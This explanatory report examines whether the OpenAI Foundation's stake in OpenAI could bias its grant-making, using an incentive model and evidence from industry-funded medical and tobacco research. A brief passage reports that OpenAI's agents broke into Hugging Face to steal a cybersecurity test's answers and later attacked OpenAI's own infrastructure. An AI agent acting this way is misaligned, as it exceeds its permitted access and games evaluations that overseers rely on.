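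The journalism grants come closer to funding scrutiny of OpenAI. The second fund supports Honolulu Civil Beat, which uses AI to make the records of Hawaii's legislature easier to search, and the American Journalism Project, which invests in local nonprofit newsrooms. The grants are unrestricted, so a newsroom that received one could use it to investigate OpenAI. But the Foundation has not described a grant for that purpose, and local newsrooms are not the most likely to undertake a long investigation of a global technology company.

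This evidence covers only what the Foundation chooses to publicise, so it does not establish that no such grants exist. The recipients of most AI resilience money are unknown, around $300 million in approvals has no announced purpose, and the descriptions of hundreds of community projects are a sentence or two at most. A full list of grants, with the purpose of each, would show whether any such grants exist.

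### What the company gives away itself

OpenAI Group has its own programmes, some of which also use the word "resilience", so it is easy to credit the Foundation with the company's gifts. In September 2026, the company committed $1 billion to cyber defence, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The company's commitment is separate from the Foundation's $1 billion in grants and consists of AI tools, training and technical help, first for operators of essential services in the United States and later for others abroad.

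Subsidised tools valued at $1 billion are not comparable with $1 billion in cash that a charity can spend as it likes. Software costs its maker less to give away than its advertised value, and recipients come to rely on the product. Hospitals and water companies may still benefit greatly from the tools.

Other company gifts follow the same pattern. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million between them in credits and access to models. OpenAI also offered vetted developers and US government partners wider access to its GPT-Rosalind model for work on defences against biological threats (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

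The company's cash gifts are much smaller, but two of them are more relevant to oversight. Alongside Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which funds science, OpenAI pledged $5 million towards a $15 million effort to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI's collection then held 719 mathematical manuscripts, after three withdrawals. Reviewers could find more errors in the collection, which would embarrass OpenAI but probably cost it little.

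In August, the company also chose 14 policy projects from more than 400 responses and gave them $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites the recipients to challenge the company's ideas. One recipient, the Institute for Security and Technology, will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control, and criteria for when companies and governments should respond.

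If governments adopted such criteria, OpenAI might have to stop a valuable research project. So the institute's work passes the test in the table more clearly than any of the Foundation's named grants, though the cash for the 14 projects averages only about $71,000 each.

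## How the stake could bias the choice of grants

Outsiders can estimate how strong a financial incentive the stake creates and work out how it might affect the Foundation's decisions, but they cannot tell from the known grants whether it has done so.

### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose a grant costs G and changes OpenAI's value by a fraction d, which is negative if the value falls. If the Foundation owns a share s of a company worth V, the grant changes the Foundation's wealth by:

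change in wealth = sVd − G

For a grant to a cancer centre, d is about zero, so the Foundation loses only the money it gives away. A grant that exposes a serious fault in ChatGPT could also reduce the value of the Foundation's shares by much more than the amount of the grant. With the Foundation's original stake of 26% and the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $2.2 billion, or about 17 times the first $130 million of AI resilience grants.

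Dilution has since reduced the stake to an estimated 22%, while the valuation has risen. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By December, OpenAI was aiming for $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

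| Stake | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's loss from a 1% fall | Multiple of $130 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | $852 billion | $2.2 billion | 17 |
| 22% | $852 billion | $1.9 billion | 14 |
| 22% | $1.25 trillion | $2.75 billion | 21 |
| 22% | $1.5 trillion | $3.3 billion | 25 |

These figures leave out the warrant. Including it would make the losses somewhat larger. The examples below use a 22% stake and a $1.25 trillion valuation, which make the shares worth $275 billion.

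A charity must also consider how much good a grant does. Call this benefit B, and measure it as the amount of money that would do the same good if the Foundation spent it on something else. If the directors regard every dollar of the Foundation's wealth as a future grant, they should approve a project when:

B > G − sVd

A $10 million grant that cut OpenAI's value by 0.01% would cost the Foundation another $27.5 million on its shares. To be worth funding, the project would have to do as much good as $37.5 million spent elsewhere, compared with $10 million for a foundation that held no OpenAI stock.

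The directors in this example could turn down a project worth three times its cost without being greedy or dishonest. They might do so because they want more money for disease research.

### Whether one grant could move the price

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a single grant could noticeably change OpenAI's value. A 1% fall would be a loss of $12.5 billion, and very few studies could cause that.

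OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Few research reports could contain worse news for OpenAI, yet investors valued the company more highly in November than in March. The valuation might have risen more without the break-in, but an ordinary critical study would probably affect it too little to measure.

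However, even a tiny effect on the company's value can be large compared with the cost of a grant. The Foundation loses about 22 cents for every dollar of value OpenAI loses. If a $5 million audit reduced the company's value by $23 million, the Foundation would lose about another $5 million, doubling the audit's cost. A $23 million drop is less than 0.002% of OpenAI's value, and losing one large customer might be enough to cause it.

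The directors would also have to average over the possible results. If an audit had a 1% chance of finding a fault that cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the average fall would be 0.05%, or about $140 million for the Foundation. But d measures only the difference the grant makes, so if a newspaper would have exposed the same fault a month later, the audit would have done little more than reveal it a month earlier.

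Ordinary changes in investors' mood move the value of the Foundation's shares far more than any of these effects would. In September, OpenAI wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, as EconoTimes reported. At the later target of $1.25 trillion, the shares are worth about $33 billion less. Nobody could detect the effect of a $5 million audit among changes of that size. A director who worried about the audit could only guess at its effect on the shares, and could not check the guess later.

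The formula also counts only the Foundation's own loss. Most of the Foundation's directors also serve the company, whose total loss is about four and a half times as large. A director who had the company's loss in mind during a Foundation meeting might therefore overestimate how much a critical grant would cost the Foundation.

### Choosing topics and recipients

The most far-reaching bias could enter before anyone applies for a grant, when the Foundation decides which problems to work on. Zaremba wrote that it chose its four AI resilience areas because they combine large, near-term risks with a chance of immediate impact. These criteria are sensible, but the work on biosecurity and cybersecurity mainly prepares society for what AI models can do, and none of the four areas covers whether companies should develop such models more slowly. Christiano, one of the Foundation's directors, thinks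 companies should stop some of their work on algorithms.

The OpenAI Foundation's second community fund asks charities to explore how AI could strengthen their work. Other funders have made different choices. Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for $10 million in grants, including for projects that "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities". Among projects that rely on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to those that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help regulators test advanced models and to make the institutions that use the test results harder to dismantle.

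Funders with different values will choose different topics for honest reasons, so the absence of a topic from a foundation's grants is only weak evidence of bias. A foundation might choose pandemic detection because pandemics can kill millions of people, whether or not it owns OpenAI stock.

Once the Foundation has chosen a topic, it still has to choose between applicants. Suppose two universities want to study how chatbots affect teenagers. One has worked with OpenAI before, and the other has a professor who testified against the company in court. The staff might prefer the first because it could get data more easily. That is a legitimate reason, but someone who wanted to avoid funding the professor could also use it as an excuse.

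For the first community fund, outside advisers reviewed applications and the board made the final decisions, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The recipients included a critic, PICO California, a network of faith and community groups in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. It received $450,000, more than twice the average grant in that round. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond the standard legal ones, and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

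This is evidence against a simple blacklist. But PICO has been pressing the Foundation to give away more money, and that pressure threatens OpenAI's sales much less than a study of harmful chatbot conversations would.

### Conditions on publication and self-censorship

A funder can reduce a study's impact by delaying it, without changing its conclusions. Suppose a grant agreement gave the Foundation 60 days to comment on a report before publication. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a report on the older model might appear after many customers had moved to the newer one. Even if the report included everything the researchers found, it would come too late to affect most buyers.

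No known grant from the Foundation has such a condition, and SecureBio says its grant leaves the whole organisation free to publish what it likes. The company made a similar promise in November, when it committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children, whose teams control their own conclusions and can publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

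Even if the grant terms are perfect, applicants may censor themselves. A charity that criticises a grant-maker risks losing money and making powerful enemies, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes. A research group hoping to renew a $10 million grant might believe that one harsh paragraph about ChatGPT would reduce its chances from 60% to 50%. Deleting the paragraph would then be worth $1 million to the group on average. The group might delete it even if the Foundation would never have held the paragraph against the group.

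SecureBio's conduct is encouraging on this point. In April 2026, while SecureBio was waiting for a decision on its grant, its AI team published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that described several safety problems. In some tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but gave much the same information when asked a related one. OpenAI had paid for the assessment, so the team already had a closer financial tie to the company than the grant would create.

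A small laboratory where the same person writes the reports and raises the funds would find the pressure harder to resist than SecureBio, which has separate teams. Nobody outside the laboratory would know what it had left out of its reports.

### A field that depends on AI wealth

If the Foundation became the main funder of research on model safety, its preferences could shape the whole field. Researchers it rejected might not find another funder, and young scientists might choose subjects they expected it to support.

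For now, there are other large funders. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). So a donor other than the OpenAI Foundation had paid to build the expertise that OpenAI needed.

But much of the new money for such work may also come from AI stock. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and its rival Anthropic list on the stock market. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies being examined. OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, which could delay some of the money.

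A donor who got rich at Anthropic would probably be happy to fund an audit of ChatGPT, but might be less willing to fund research that made investors doubt the whole industry. Having several funders therefore protects criticism of OpenAI better than it protects criticism of advanced AI in general.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, avoids part of this problem by refusing donations from employees of leading AI companies. It still uses model access and free usage that the companies provide, so its work partly depends on their permission.

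Small grants can also create ties between researchers and OpenAI. In late 2025, OpenAI started a $2 million programme for research on AI's harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that some critics called this "grantwashing". They feared that it would draw researchers into conflicts of interest and discourage independent inquiry while leaving the largest risks unaddressed. But if critics refused all money that came from AI, some useful studies would never happen.

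### Grants that bring OpenAI customers

The stake could also bias the Foundation towards projects that raise OpenAI's value. The Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation will give between $500,000 and $2 million each to nonprofits that help city governments use advanced AI. The programme will cost $50 million, part of which Rockefeller will pay, and aims to reach up to 100 million residents. If it raised OpenAI's value by 0.01%, the OpenAI Foundation's shares would gain $27.5 million, more than half of the programme's total cost.

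Under the model, a project like this could be chosen for a grant over a more useful one that brought OpenAI no customers. Catherine Bracy, the head of the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that however much the Foundation spent, it was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

The known grants do not support such a sweeping judgement, since neither the second community fund nor the medical datasets favour OpenAI over its competitors. Bracy's criticism fits the city programme better, but flood warnings and faster public services would be worth having even if OpenAI profited from them.

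### Money the Foundation cannot soon spend

A defender could reply that a loss on the shares would hardly affect the Foundation's charitable work. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 275 years to give away $275 billion. The shares could lose nine tenths of their value and still cover the $25 billion pledge. A 1% fall might not lead the Foundation to cancel any grants for decades.

The model can include this point by giving lost share value a weight w, so that the Foundation approves a grant when:

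B > G − wsVd

If w is 1, losing a dollar of share value is as bad as losing a dollar from this year's grant budget. If w is 0.1, it is a tenth as bad, and the $10 million grant in the earlier example would need to do only about $12.8 million worth of good, instead of $37.5 million. If w is zero, the directors should ignore the share price.

This is probably the best argument that the Foundation can risk funding work that might hurt OpenAI, even lawsuits and campaigns for strict laws. But the argument would be weaker if the Foundation spent faster, as critics want. If it gave away $13 billion a year, a fall in the share price would affect its grants much sooner.

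OpenAI also needs money now, even if the Foundation, with its great wealth, does not. A damaging audit during a funding round could lower the price investors pay for shares or drive an investor away. Directors who sit on both boards might therefore be cautious about funding such audits.

### The duty to serve the mission

The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission. If a lawsuit against OpenAI were the best way to make AI benefit humanity, that duty would be a reason to fund it. In principle, the same applies to every kind of oversight, however much it would harm the company.

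Directors have to decide what serves the mission, and they may believe that OpenAI's success does. Taylor wrote that both the business and the Foundation would advance the mission. Someone who thinks OpenAI is more careful than its competitors could oppose a pause at OpenAI for fear that a less careful company would take the lead. That person might hold the same view even if the Foundation owned no shares.

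The belief may be correct, but it makes the financial conflict harder to recognise, because a director who holds it can oppose a grant for two reasons and sincerely mention only the non-financial one. In the model, this director would reduce B for any project that slowed OpenAI down, and would also subtract the loss on the shares.

Directors who doubt that OpenAI's success is good for the world could correct this bias. When Christiano joined the board, the OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He can argue for an unpopular grant, but he cannot approve one alone.

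### When safety raises the share price

Some oversight could make OpenAI more valuable. A hospital that wants to use ChatGPT cannot easily check whether the model is safe, and has good reason to doubt OpenAI's own assurances. A good result from a respected outside laboratory could persuade it to buy. The laboratory's approval would persuade few buyers if it were known to approve every model, so OpenAI would gain most from testers it could not influence.

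OpenAI made a related argument in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which says that independent research "remains essential" and that AI companies have no special advantage in many kinds of inquiry. The company gave $7.5 million for such work through an outside fund. Its former policy chief, Miles Brundage, has founded AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for independent safety audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

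Oversight can also prevent expensive accidents. Suppose testers find a fault before a model's release, and the delay needed to fix it costs OpenAI 0.1% of its value. If the fault were not fixed, it would have a 10% chance of causing an accident that cut OpenAI's value by 5%, an average loss of 0.5%. Fixing it therefore leaves OpenAI 0.4% better off on average, which is worth about $1.1 billion to the Foundation. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to record such incidents and allow deeper investigations of the worst ones. An investigation that prevented a repeat could easily save more money than it cost.

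This reasoning works only for harm that OpenAI would have to pay for. If a model helped someone start an epidemic and nobody could trace its role, millions of people might suffer while the share price hardly moved. A liability law that made AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause would bring OpenAI's interests closer to the public's, but it would also raise OpenAI's expected costs as soon as it passed. The stake therefore gives the Foundation a reason not to fund a campaign for such a law, even though the law would do the most to align the Foundation's wealth with safety.

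If OpenAI alone paused development, that could also prevent an accident, but the company would lose sales. If every company paused, OpenAI would lose less and might gain some protection from newer rivals. Research that compares companies can help the public but hurt OpenAI. If a test showed that a competitor's model was safer, customers would be right to switch to it.

| Kind of oversight | Could it raise trust in OpenAI? | Could preventing accidents repay its cost to OpenAI? |
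|---|---|---|
| Finding faults before release | Yes, if OpenAI fixes them | Yes |
| Publishing tests of products already on sale | Yes, if the results are good | Often, though some harm may already have happened |
| Comparing companies' models | Only if OpenAI does well | Sometimes, but customers may leave |
| Making companies liable for more harm | A little | Rarely, because OpenAI would pay for more of the harm |
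| Pausing development | A little | Only if the accident would cost OpenAI more than the lost sales |

### Three imagined proposals

Suppose the Foundation receives three proposals, each for $10 million. One would build a detector for new viruses. Another would pay for an independent audit of ChatGPT. The third would fund a lawsuit against OpenAI on behalf of people who say the chatbot harmed them. The probabilities and price effects below are invented.

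The detector has no effect on OpenAI's value. The lawsuit has a 10% chance of succeeding, and success would cut OpenAI's value by 2%, so the expected fall is 0.2%. A 0.2% fall would cost the Foundation $550 million.

The audit has a 90% chance of finding nothing serious, which would raise OpenAI's value by 0.01%, and a 10% chance of finding a bad fault, which would cut it by 0.5%. On average, the audit would lower OpenAI's value by 0.041%, a loss of $113 million for the Foundation.

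This calculation assumes that, without the audit, the fault would have stayed hidden and done OpenAI no harm. If the fault instead had a 60% chance of causing an accident that cut OpenAI's value by 1%, leaving it alone would cost OpenAI 0.6% of its value on average, slightly more than the 0.5% cost of exposing it. The audit would then raise OpenAI's value by an average of 0.019%, and the Foundation would gain $52 million.

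| Proposal | Average effect on the Foundation's shares | Benefit needed if lost share value counts fully | Benefit needed if it counts a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus detector | None | $10 million | $10 million |
| Audit, if the fault would have stayed hidden | −$113 million | $123 million | $21 million |
| Audit, if the fault would probably have caused an accident | +$52 million | None, because the audit pays for itself | $5 million |
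| Lawsuit | −$550 million | $560 million | $65 million |

The detector is the easiest of the three to approve, and the Foundation has approved a real one at SecureBio. That decision is weak evidence of how the stake affects the Foundation's judgement, because a foundation with no OpenAI shares would have had the same reasons to approve it.

The Foundation's incentive to refuse funding is strongest for the lawsuit, but it would also have a good reason to refuse. It appoints OpenAI's directors, so if it thought the company was harming people, it could demand changes and replace directors who resisted, which would be quicker than paying somebody else to sue. That reason would be much weaker if the Foundation knew about the harm and did not use its power.

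The audit's value depends mostly on what would have happened without it to a fault that nobody has found yet. Two honest reviewers could disagree about that, and a reviewer who would rather not fund the audit could choose the assumption that makes it look less valuable without saying anything false. The Foundation would also have to consider how much the auditors could see. After the Hugging Face break-in, two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay METR for the assessment, but its scope left out a later attack by the agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. An audit with similar limits might miss the worst faults, so the Foundation could reasonably reject it as poor value. It could also use its control of the company to get the auditors better access.

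## What studies of industry funding show

The Foundation has a financial reason to avoid some grants, but people do not always act on such reasons. Researchers have studied the effects of funders' interests most thoroughly in medicine, where companies have long paid for tests of their own products.

### Drug and device trials

The standard source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers include more than 8,000 trials.

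The review reports its findings as risk ratios, which divide the rate of an outcome in one group by the rate in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for favourable results was 1.27. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would find the same.

| Outcome in company-sponsored studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
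|---|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harm favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| The trial had satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had too few papers on harm to tell whether sponsorship made a difference in those papers.

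Poor methods do not explain the gap. Reviewers usually judge a trial with a risk-of-bias checklist, which includes whether the researchers concealed in advance which treatment each patient would get and whether they kept track of patients who left. Company-sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of these points, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is receiving which treatment.

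A trial can pass every item on the checklist and still be designed around a question that suits its sponsor. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) lists the choices a company can make before a trial starts, including the competing drug, the dose, the patients and the length of treatment. For example, Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, backed a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort and reported in 2001 that the herb did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's strongest advocates recommended it only for milder cases.

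A checklist also cannot account for unpublished trials. If a company runs four trials and publishes only the one with the best results, that trial may still deserve a perfect score.

### Comparing the same drugs under different funders

Companies might get better results because they sponsor better drugs. To rule this out, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

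For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that its manufacturer sponsored, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of two points. By her calculation, sponsorship was therefore associated with an extra 14 points of apparent benefit.

Oostrom found that, across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. Companies also fund more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors. A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials therefore can't separate bias from companies' good judgement about which drugs deserve a trial.

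Much of the remaining effect came from leaving out unpublished trials. Oostrom had data on 77 of them, and adding them to the sample reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more unpublished trials probably remain unknown. If each of the 77 stood for four similar trials, the effect would fall by about half, and if companies and universities had run four trials for every one in her whole sample, it would fall by about 90%. These rough estimates assume the missing trials resemble the ones she found. The trial and patient characteristics she could measure explained only about 4% of the effect, though with a wide margin of error.

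From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients, which made it harder to hide disappointing results. The sponsorship effect then shrank. Other rules and habits were also changing, so registration may not fully explain the decline.

Results also seem to be more favourable when companies have more control. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both rates are high partly because trials that find an effective treatment are cited more often.

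Industry-funded studies do not always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry funding. This may be because companies want accurate results from animal studies before deciding whether to spend millions on human trials. Even so, the industry-sponsored studies more often reached conclusions favourable to statins (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 others).

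Evidence on spin (describing results more favourably than they deserve) is also mixed. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* cites a large meta-analysis that found no clear difference in spin between industry-sponsored and other research.

Some of the largest effects come from very small samples. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificial sweeteners and weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. The risk ratio was about 17, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 127.

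### Which questions companies pay for

A funder can also affect what people know, without influencing any result, by funding research on some questions and not others. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Fabbri and colleagues of 36 articles on this subject. Nineteen found that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. Medical companies paid for studies of drugs and devices, while food companies often studied single nutrients instead of whole diets, which helped them advertise products containing those nutrients.

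This is hardly surprising, and it may do little harm if other funders cover the neglected questions. Seven studies of internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries are more troubling, because they describe deliberate attempts to set research agendas that would support companies' policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. However, such documents often become public because the company was sued, so the firms in these studies may have behaved worse than most.

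A separate review looked at research that food companies had funded. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre owned by Mars had published enough detail to analyse, and more than 40% of the research they funded was on physical activity. The reviewers thought this supported journalists' reports that Coca-Cola had tried to shift attention from sugary drinks to lack of exercise as a cause of obesity.

Research on exercise can be sound and useful, and so can the work the OpenAI Foundation funds on Alzheimer's and pandemic detection. But the exercise research that Coca-Cola funded offered a rival explanation for a harm the company's products helped to cause, and none of the Foundation's known grants do that. A closer equivalent would be a large programme that studied how parents cause teenagers' problems with chatbots but funded no research on the chatbots' design.

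Experts disagree about how much company money changes what universities study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some earlier studies found university research shifting towards companies' needs, while others found no significant shift. Many of these studies relied on interviews and surveys, and researchers may not notice what has influenced their choice of subject. In the studies that Fabbri's team reviewed, researchers who accepted industry money also tended to view industry's role more favourably than those who did not.

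### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The closest parallel to the OpenAI Foundation in this literature is the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a charity funded by a cigarette company. In 2017, Philip Morris International promised the new charity $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in total. The charity's stated aim was to end smoking. Philip Morris was developing e-cigarettes and heated tobacco products, so it could profit if smokers switched from cigarettes to these.

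Derek Yach, the charity's first president, described the relationship "less as a conflict of interest than a confluence of interest", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. OpenAI similarly argues that its commercial success and its mission advance together. Both arguments are partly right, which makes it harder to see where the interests diverge. Smokers who switch to a less harmful product may benefit along with Philip Morris, but the company loses a customer when someone gives up nicotine altogether.

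The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a charity funded by Philip Morris International, said its bylaws prevented tobacco companies from influencing how it spent its money. Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone checked that claim against the charity's governing documents in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’* and found multiple loopholes, particularly on conflicts of interest. They also argued that better documents would not have been enough, because the charity's purpose and leader had already been settled in a private arrangement paid for by the company.

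The funding agreement limited the charity's research to "tobacco harm reduction", which largely means moving smokers to less dangerous products, and left out broader measures to control tobacco. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) found that a 2020 revision changed a promise that the charity would be "free from influence" to "free from improper influence". The new text also expressly allowed the charity to exchange information with Philip Morris.

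Many researchers refused to work with the charity. The World Health Organization said it would not work with it and urged governments to do the same. *Heated tobacco products* reports that the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada ruled out collaboration in January 2018. The development charity BRAC Bangladesh returned its grant. After its health sciences staff objected, the University of Cape Town said it would take no more money from the charity.

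One journal also cancelled a special issue when its managing editor learned of the tobacco connection. Another published nine articles by the charity's staff and grantees in 2020, and the two editors in charge also had financial links to the charity. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine because of "credible concerns" about the editing.

Legg and colleagues collected more than 700 documents and other items about the charity over four years. They found that the articles it funded included all seven kinds of "safe" research that earlier work had identified as useful to industry, such as studies that present a company's products as the solution or blame smoking on individuals. This is good evidence that the research suited Philip Morris, but weaker evidence that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because a scientist who believed in e-cigarettes might write many of the same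 things without industry funding.

Most of this evidence comes from the charity's opponents. Legg's team works at the University of Bath, whose tobacco researchers also run the Tobacco Tactics website. Bero helped analyse the governing documents and also co-wrote the Cochrane review and the review of research agendas. The studies are therefore less independent of one another than they look. The researchers' shared views do not make the findings wrong, however, and anyone can check the wording of the agreements.

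Philip Morris soon reduced its payments, to $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2022. In 2023, it ended the agreement and paid a final $140 million, bringing the total since 2017 to $407 million. The charity's incoming chief executive, Cliff Douglas, had campaigned against tobacco for many years. He told Asian Trader that the charity would take no more money from the nicotine industry and would look for new funders.

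In May 2024 the charity became Global Action to End Smoking. WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) repeated WHO's refusal to work with it because it was still operating on Philip Morris's money. Douglas left in June 2025. The charity had found no large new donor by then, and it ended the year with $115.4 million, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*.

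By the end of 2024, the charity had put most of its remaining money into US corporate bonds, so its wealth no longer depended much on nicotine sales. But most of that year's $19.5 million in grants went to the same recipients as before, according to Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025), a brief from a group that campaigns against the tobacco industry. The staff and grantees may have kept habits they formed under Philip Morris, or they may always have believed in harm reduction, in which case the company had gained by funding people who already agreed with it.

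### Company money in AI research

Researchers know more about how common financial ties to industry are in AI than about how those ties affect research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry and argued that both used academic funding to appear socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, affect which questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics. The paper appeared two years before ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. Its comparison shows that technology companies had similar opportunities to influence research, but it cannot show how much either industry changed it.

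*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in a third of peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. It makes no claim about whether these conflicts were harmful. Many researchers work with companies because companies have the computing power and money.

Readers often do not know about authors' industry ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors had business affiliations that it did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies that new regulation might affect. They may have held the same opinions without those affiliations, but a legislator reading the article could not have taken the affiliations into account.

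Scientists generally know to report payments and shares. They are less consistent about reporting past funding, collaboration and special access to data, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). This gap matters for research on advanced models, which often depends on access from the companies. The paper also suggests that companies register their studies in advance, which would reveal how much research they start and never publish. Repeating Oostrom's calculation for AI would be very hard without such a register.

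### How far the evidence applies to the OpenAI Foundation

The medical figures probably overstate how much the Foundation's money would change a study's results. Drug companies usually run their own trials. Sismondo reports that 70–75% of what they spend on trials goes to contract research firms, and that company statisticians and ghostwriters often produce the analysis and the first draft. A foundation that gives a grant to a university has much less control. SecureBio's grant also lets it publish what it likes, so the Foundation could not suppress an unwelcome result as a drug company can.

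The evidence on research agendas applies more directly to the Foundation, because a grant-maker's main job is choosing topics and recipients. Like the companies in those studies, the Foundation has a large financial interest in one industry, and applicants want its money.

Charitable status does not guarantee independent research. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was a charity that filed the tax return of a private foundation, the class with the stricter rules, and its research still stayed within the limits that Philip Morris had set. OpenAI's defenders can point out that the OpenAI Foundation has a legal duty to its mission, whereas a drug company is supposed to make money, but the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was a charity too.

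The OpenAI Foundation's broad mission is a better defence. No known agreement confines the foundation to subjects that help sell ChatGPT, and it has given large sums to medical research with little commercial value to OpenAI. It also owns its shares outright, so the company cannot punish it by cutting off its income, as Philip Morris could. But its wealth depends on the company, and most of its directors also help run the company.

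An independent test of OpenAI's models would be the nearest equivalent to a drug trial, especially if it compared them with a competitor's. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 39% when she compared company-funded trials with those that had no industry sponsor, and 83% when all the trials had industry funding and rival manufacturers had opposite interests in the result. A comparison of ChatGPT and Claude would therefore deserve particular caution if someone with a large stake in OpenAI or Anthropic had paid for it.

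Even a strong link between the Foundation's money and favourable conclusions would not prove that the money had distorted any study. Suppose 100 research groups study AI. Half are optimistic about OpenAI and half are sceptical, and each would publish the same conclusions whoever funded it. If the Foundation funds 40 of the optimists and 10 of the sceptics, 80% of the groups it funds will reach favourable conclusions, compared with 20% of the rest.

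The Foundation might have chosen this way because the optimists wrote better proposals, or because it preferred their opinions. Either way, if a grant doubles the number of papers a group can write, the optimists' share of all papers rises from 50% to 60%.

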